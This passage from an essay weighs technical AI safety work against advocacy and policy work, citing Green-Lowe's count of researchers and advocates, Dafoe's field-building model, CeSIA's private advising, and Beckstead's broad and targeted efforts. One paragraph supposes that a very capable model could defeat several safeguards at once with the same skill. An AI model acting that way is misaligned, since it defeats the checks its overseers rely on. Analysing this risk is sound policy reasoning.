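It also takes longer to find out whether indirect work is effective. An engineer who builds a filter can measure within days how many dangerous requests it blocks. An advocacy group that runs one campaign a year, with a 20% chance of winning each, has a 33% chance of winning none in five years. If its chance of winning each campaign were 10%, it would have a 59% chance of winning none. A donor would therefore learn little from five years of failure about which kind of group it was funding. Donors can look at smaller signs of progress, such as whether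 legislators adopt a group's wording, but these are further from the results they care about.

Campaigners also need effective measures to demand. Regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars only because laboratories had a repeatable way to measure fuel use. A law that requires tests for dangerous AI models will achieve little if the tests miss most of those models. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and the test it requires would catch 30% of dangerous models. The chance of catching any particular dangerous model is then 6%. Campaigners who raised the bill's chance of passing to 30% would increase this to 9%, and engineers who improved the test to catch 60% would increase it to 12%.

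Technical and indirect work depend on each other, since even a perfect test catches nothing if no developer uses it. The next dollar is best spent on the kind of work whose results it can increase by the larger proportion, and that may change after a technical breakthrough or an election.

### How many researchers does each advocate need?

People who agree that indirect work matters still disagree about how indirect it should be. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2025 that the field had far too many researchers. Using public job descriptions, he counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 56 full-time advocates. He ranked their work by how directly it changed developers' incentives.

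| Steps removed | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing and enforcing laws |
| 1 | Persuading legislators and officials |
| 2 | Drafting bills, or running polls that advocates can use |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals, or suggesting new ones |
| 4 | Studying general questions, such as how AI could cause a catastrophe |

Green-Lowe thinks each group should be larger than the groups that support it. Suppose a researcher's paper makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 1,000 advocates, the paper is worth ten extra advocates. With 56, it is worth about half of one, so the researcher would do more good by becoming an advocate. Green-Lowe also found plenty for advocates to do. In December 2024, he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

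He had an interest in this conclusion, since most of the large donors to AI safety had refused to fund his group. His count also rests on quick judgments about job titles, although he still got a ratio of almost three to one after allowing for researchers who do some advocacy. A better objection is that advocates can use a good paper for years, and there may be many more advocates when a political opportunity comes.

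Green-Lowe also thinks the exact quality of a policy matters less than the news and the strength of the coalition behind it, and that almost any policy would be better than doing nothing. He may be right about what gets a bill passed. But some policies are worse than nothing, such as the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability, and identifying them requires reading the details.

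In 2020, Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to value governance research even if advocates never use it. He contrasted a "product model", in which research is valuable for the questions it answers, with a "field-building model", in which it also gives people expertise, contacts and credibility. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the answers. If so, the research is worth about five times as much as its answers alone.

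Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But nobody could have written a useful plan that early, because the negotiations depended on espionage, bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the personalities involved. The most serious American plan needed scientists like Robert Oppenheimer, who understood the technology and had access to people in power. Dafoe concludes that a plan written many years in advance for controlling AI would almost certainly fail, but that trying to write one prepares people to help later.

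The 80% figure is only Dafoe's estimate, and it would be hard to prove wrong, because almost anyone who writes an unread paper can claim to have learned something from it. Advocates also learn, make contacts and train junior colleagues, so their work might deserve the same credit for indirect benefits. Dafoe advises most researchers to focus on doing good research. He adds that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. With three major AI bills before Congress, some problems have probably reached that point.

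### Public campaigns and private advice

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued in July 2026 that people in AI safety overlook work that the public never sees. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each to a single policymaker. He thinks that in France, two or three people in the executive branch matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament.

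A campaigner who visits hundreds of legislators can give each of them an alarming speech, because one bad meeting does little harm. An adviser with only three officials to persuade has to be more careful. Segerie recommends helping the officials with whatever they are working on, and raising the larger dangers once they trust the adviser. CeSIA worked this way on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which companies report on their safety practices, and got a question about whistleblower protection added to the list of questions.

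Critics replied that private advice goes uncorrected, so a weak memo might mislead an official for months, whereas a weak argument in a newspaper attracts objections. An adviser who depends on access may also hesitate to bring bad news, and can suddenly lose that access after an election. Segerie measures success partly by how often officials adopt CeSIA's recommendations in their documents. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly adopt recommendations they were already willing to accept.

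Segerie concedes that public pressure may have created the opportunities that insiders used. He doesn't claim that CeSIA caused most of the successes he attributes to insiders, and he wants both kinds of work to continue. His argument is strongest for countries like France, where a few officials make the decisions. It is weaker for the United States, where, as he recognises, a hostile administration could block much of the insiders' work until 2028.

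Part of this dispute rests on the engineering question of whether safeguards fail independently. Insiders often win small safeguards one at a time. If four safeguards each independently miss 20% of dangerous acts, only 0.16% get past all four, so each addition is well worth pursuing. But if a very capable model can defeat all four with the same skill, up to 20% may get through. People who expect this have more reason to campaign publicly for a halt than to negotiate for a fifth safeguard.

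### Broad and targeted efforts

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished targeted attempts to influence the distant future from broad ones. A targeted attempt prepares for a particular challenge, while a broad one makes people better at dealing with whatever comes. He compared the two in a talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. In 2017, 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* summarised the choice as between changes that matter greatly in a few scenarios and changes that help in many.

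To show the appeal of broad efforts, Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to have good long-distance communication. Designing telephones would be pointless, because he knows nothing about electricity. He would do better to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies, so that later generations could work out the details.

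The philosopher Toby Ord gives two replies, which the EA Forum article summarises. First, most of the risk of human extinction now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, which we can study directly, whereas nobody in 1500 could study telephones. Second, broad efforts such as education receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones, so an extra dollar for broad efforts probably achieves less.

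Ord's first reply applies well to AI, because researchers can already experiment on the systems they are worried about. But neither side of this debate corresponds exactly to direct or indirect work. A campaign for compulsory AI testing, for instance, is indirect but targeted at one danger. The telephone example therefore supports improving schools and governments more than lobbying about AI. Ord's funding figure is likewise an argument against general education as a cause, not against AI campaigns.

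### Timelines, existing spending and skills

Almost all of these arguments depend on how soon very powerful AI arrives. The institute with a 10% annual chance of closure was worth five times as much as the one with a 50% chance. If only the next three years matter, their values are $27 million and $17.5 million, so durability matters much less. Similarly, a campaign might have a 30% chance of winning a law but need four years to do it. If there is a 60% chance that the decisive moment comes sooner, its chance of winning in time is only 12%. For the same reason, *The longtermist AI governance landscape* considers it less promising to build a large field of experts slowly if advanced AI is near.

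Short timelines do not favour all direct work, though. Some safety research could take a decade, while the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days. Dafoe thinks people who expect superintelligence soon should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, which could mean advising them or doing research for them. Whittlestone recommends writing policies now that no government would yet accept, so that they are ready if political interest suddenly returns. This preparation makes sense even for people unsure how much time is left.

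How much others already spend matters because the easiest opportunities are usually taken first. If every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, adding $10 million to a field that has $10 million achieves as much as adding $1 billion to a field that has $1 billion. Developers already pay for much commercially useful safety research, so this reasoning favours advocacy if Green-Lowe's count is still roughly right. But his count is from 2025, and a field can be small because its work is unusually hard. Spending also varies within each field, so an ignored question about insurance might be a better use of money than the fiftieth advertisement in a congressional race.

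The best choice for the field as a whole may still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose an engineer could prevent $5 million of harm a year by designing tests, or $2 million by lobbying. A former congressional aide could prevent $1 million by designing tests, or $3 million by lobbying. Together they do the most good if the engineer designs tests and the aide lobbies, even if advocacy is short of people. An engineer who wants to influence policy could instead design a test that legislators could require.

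Green-Lowe wants as many researchers as possible to retrain as advocates, even if it takes them months. Yet he says that the best advocates enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly sense their feelings, and that few researchers have these traits. Those who do should probably take his advice, unless they already work for a developer and would lose real influence there by leaving.
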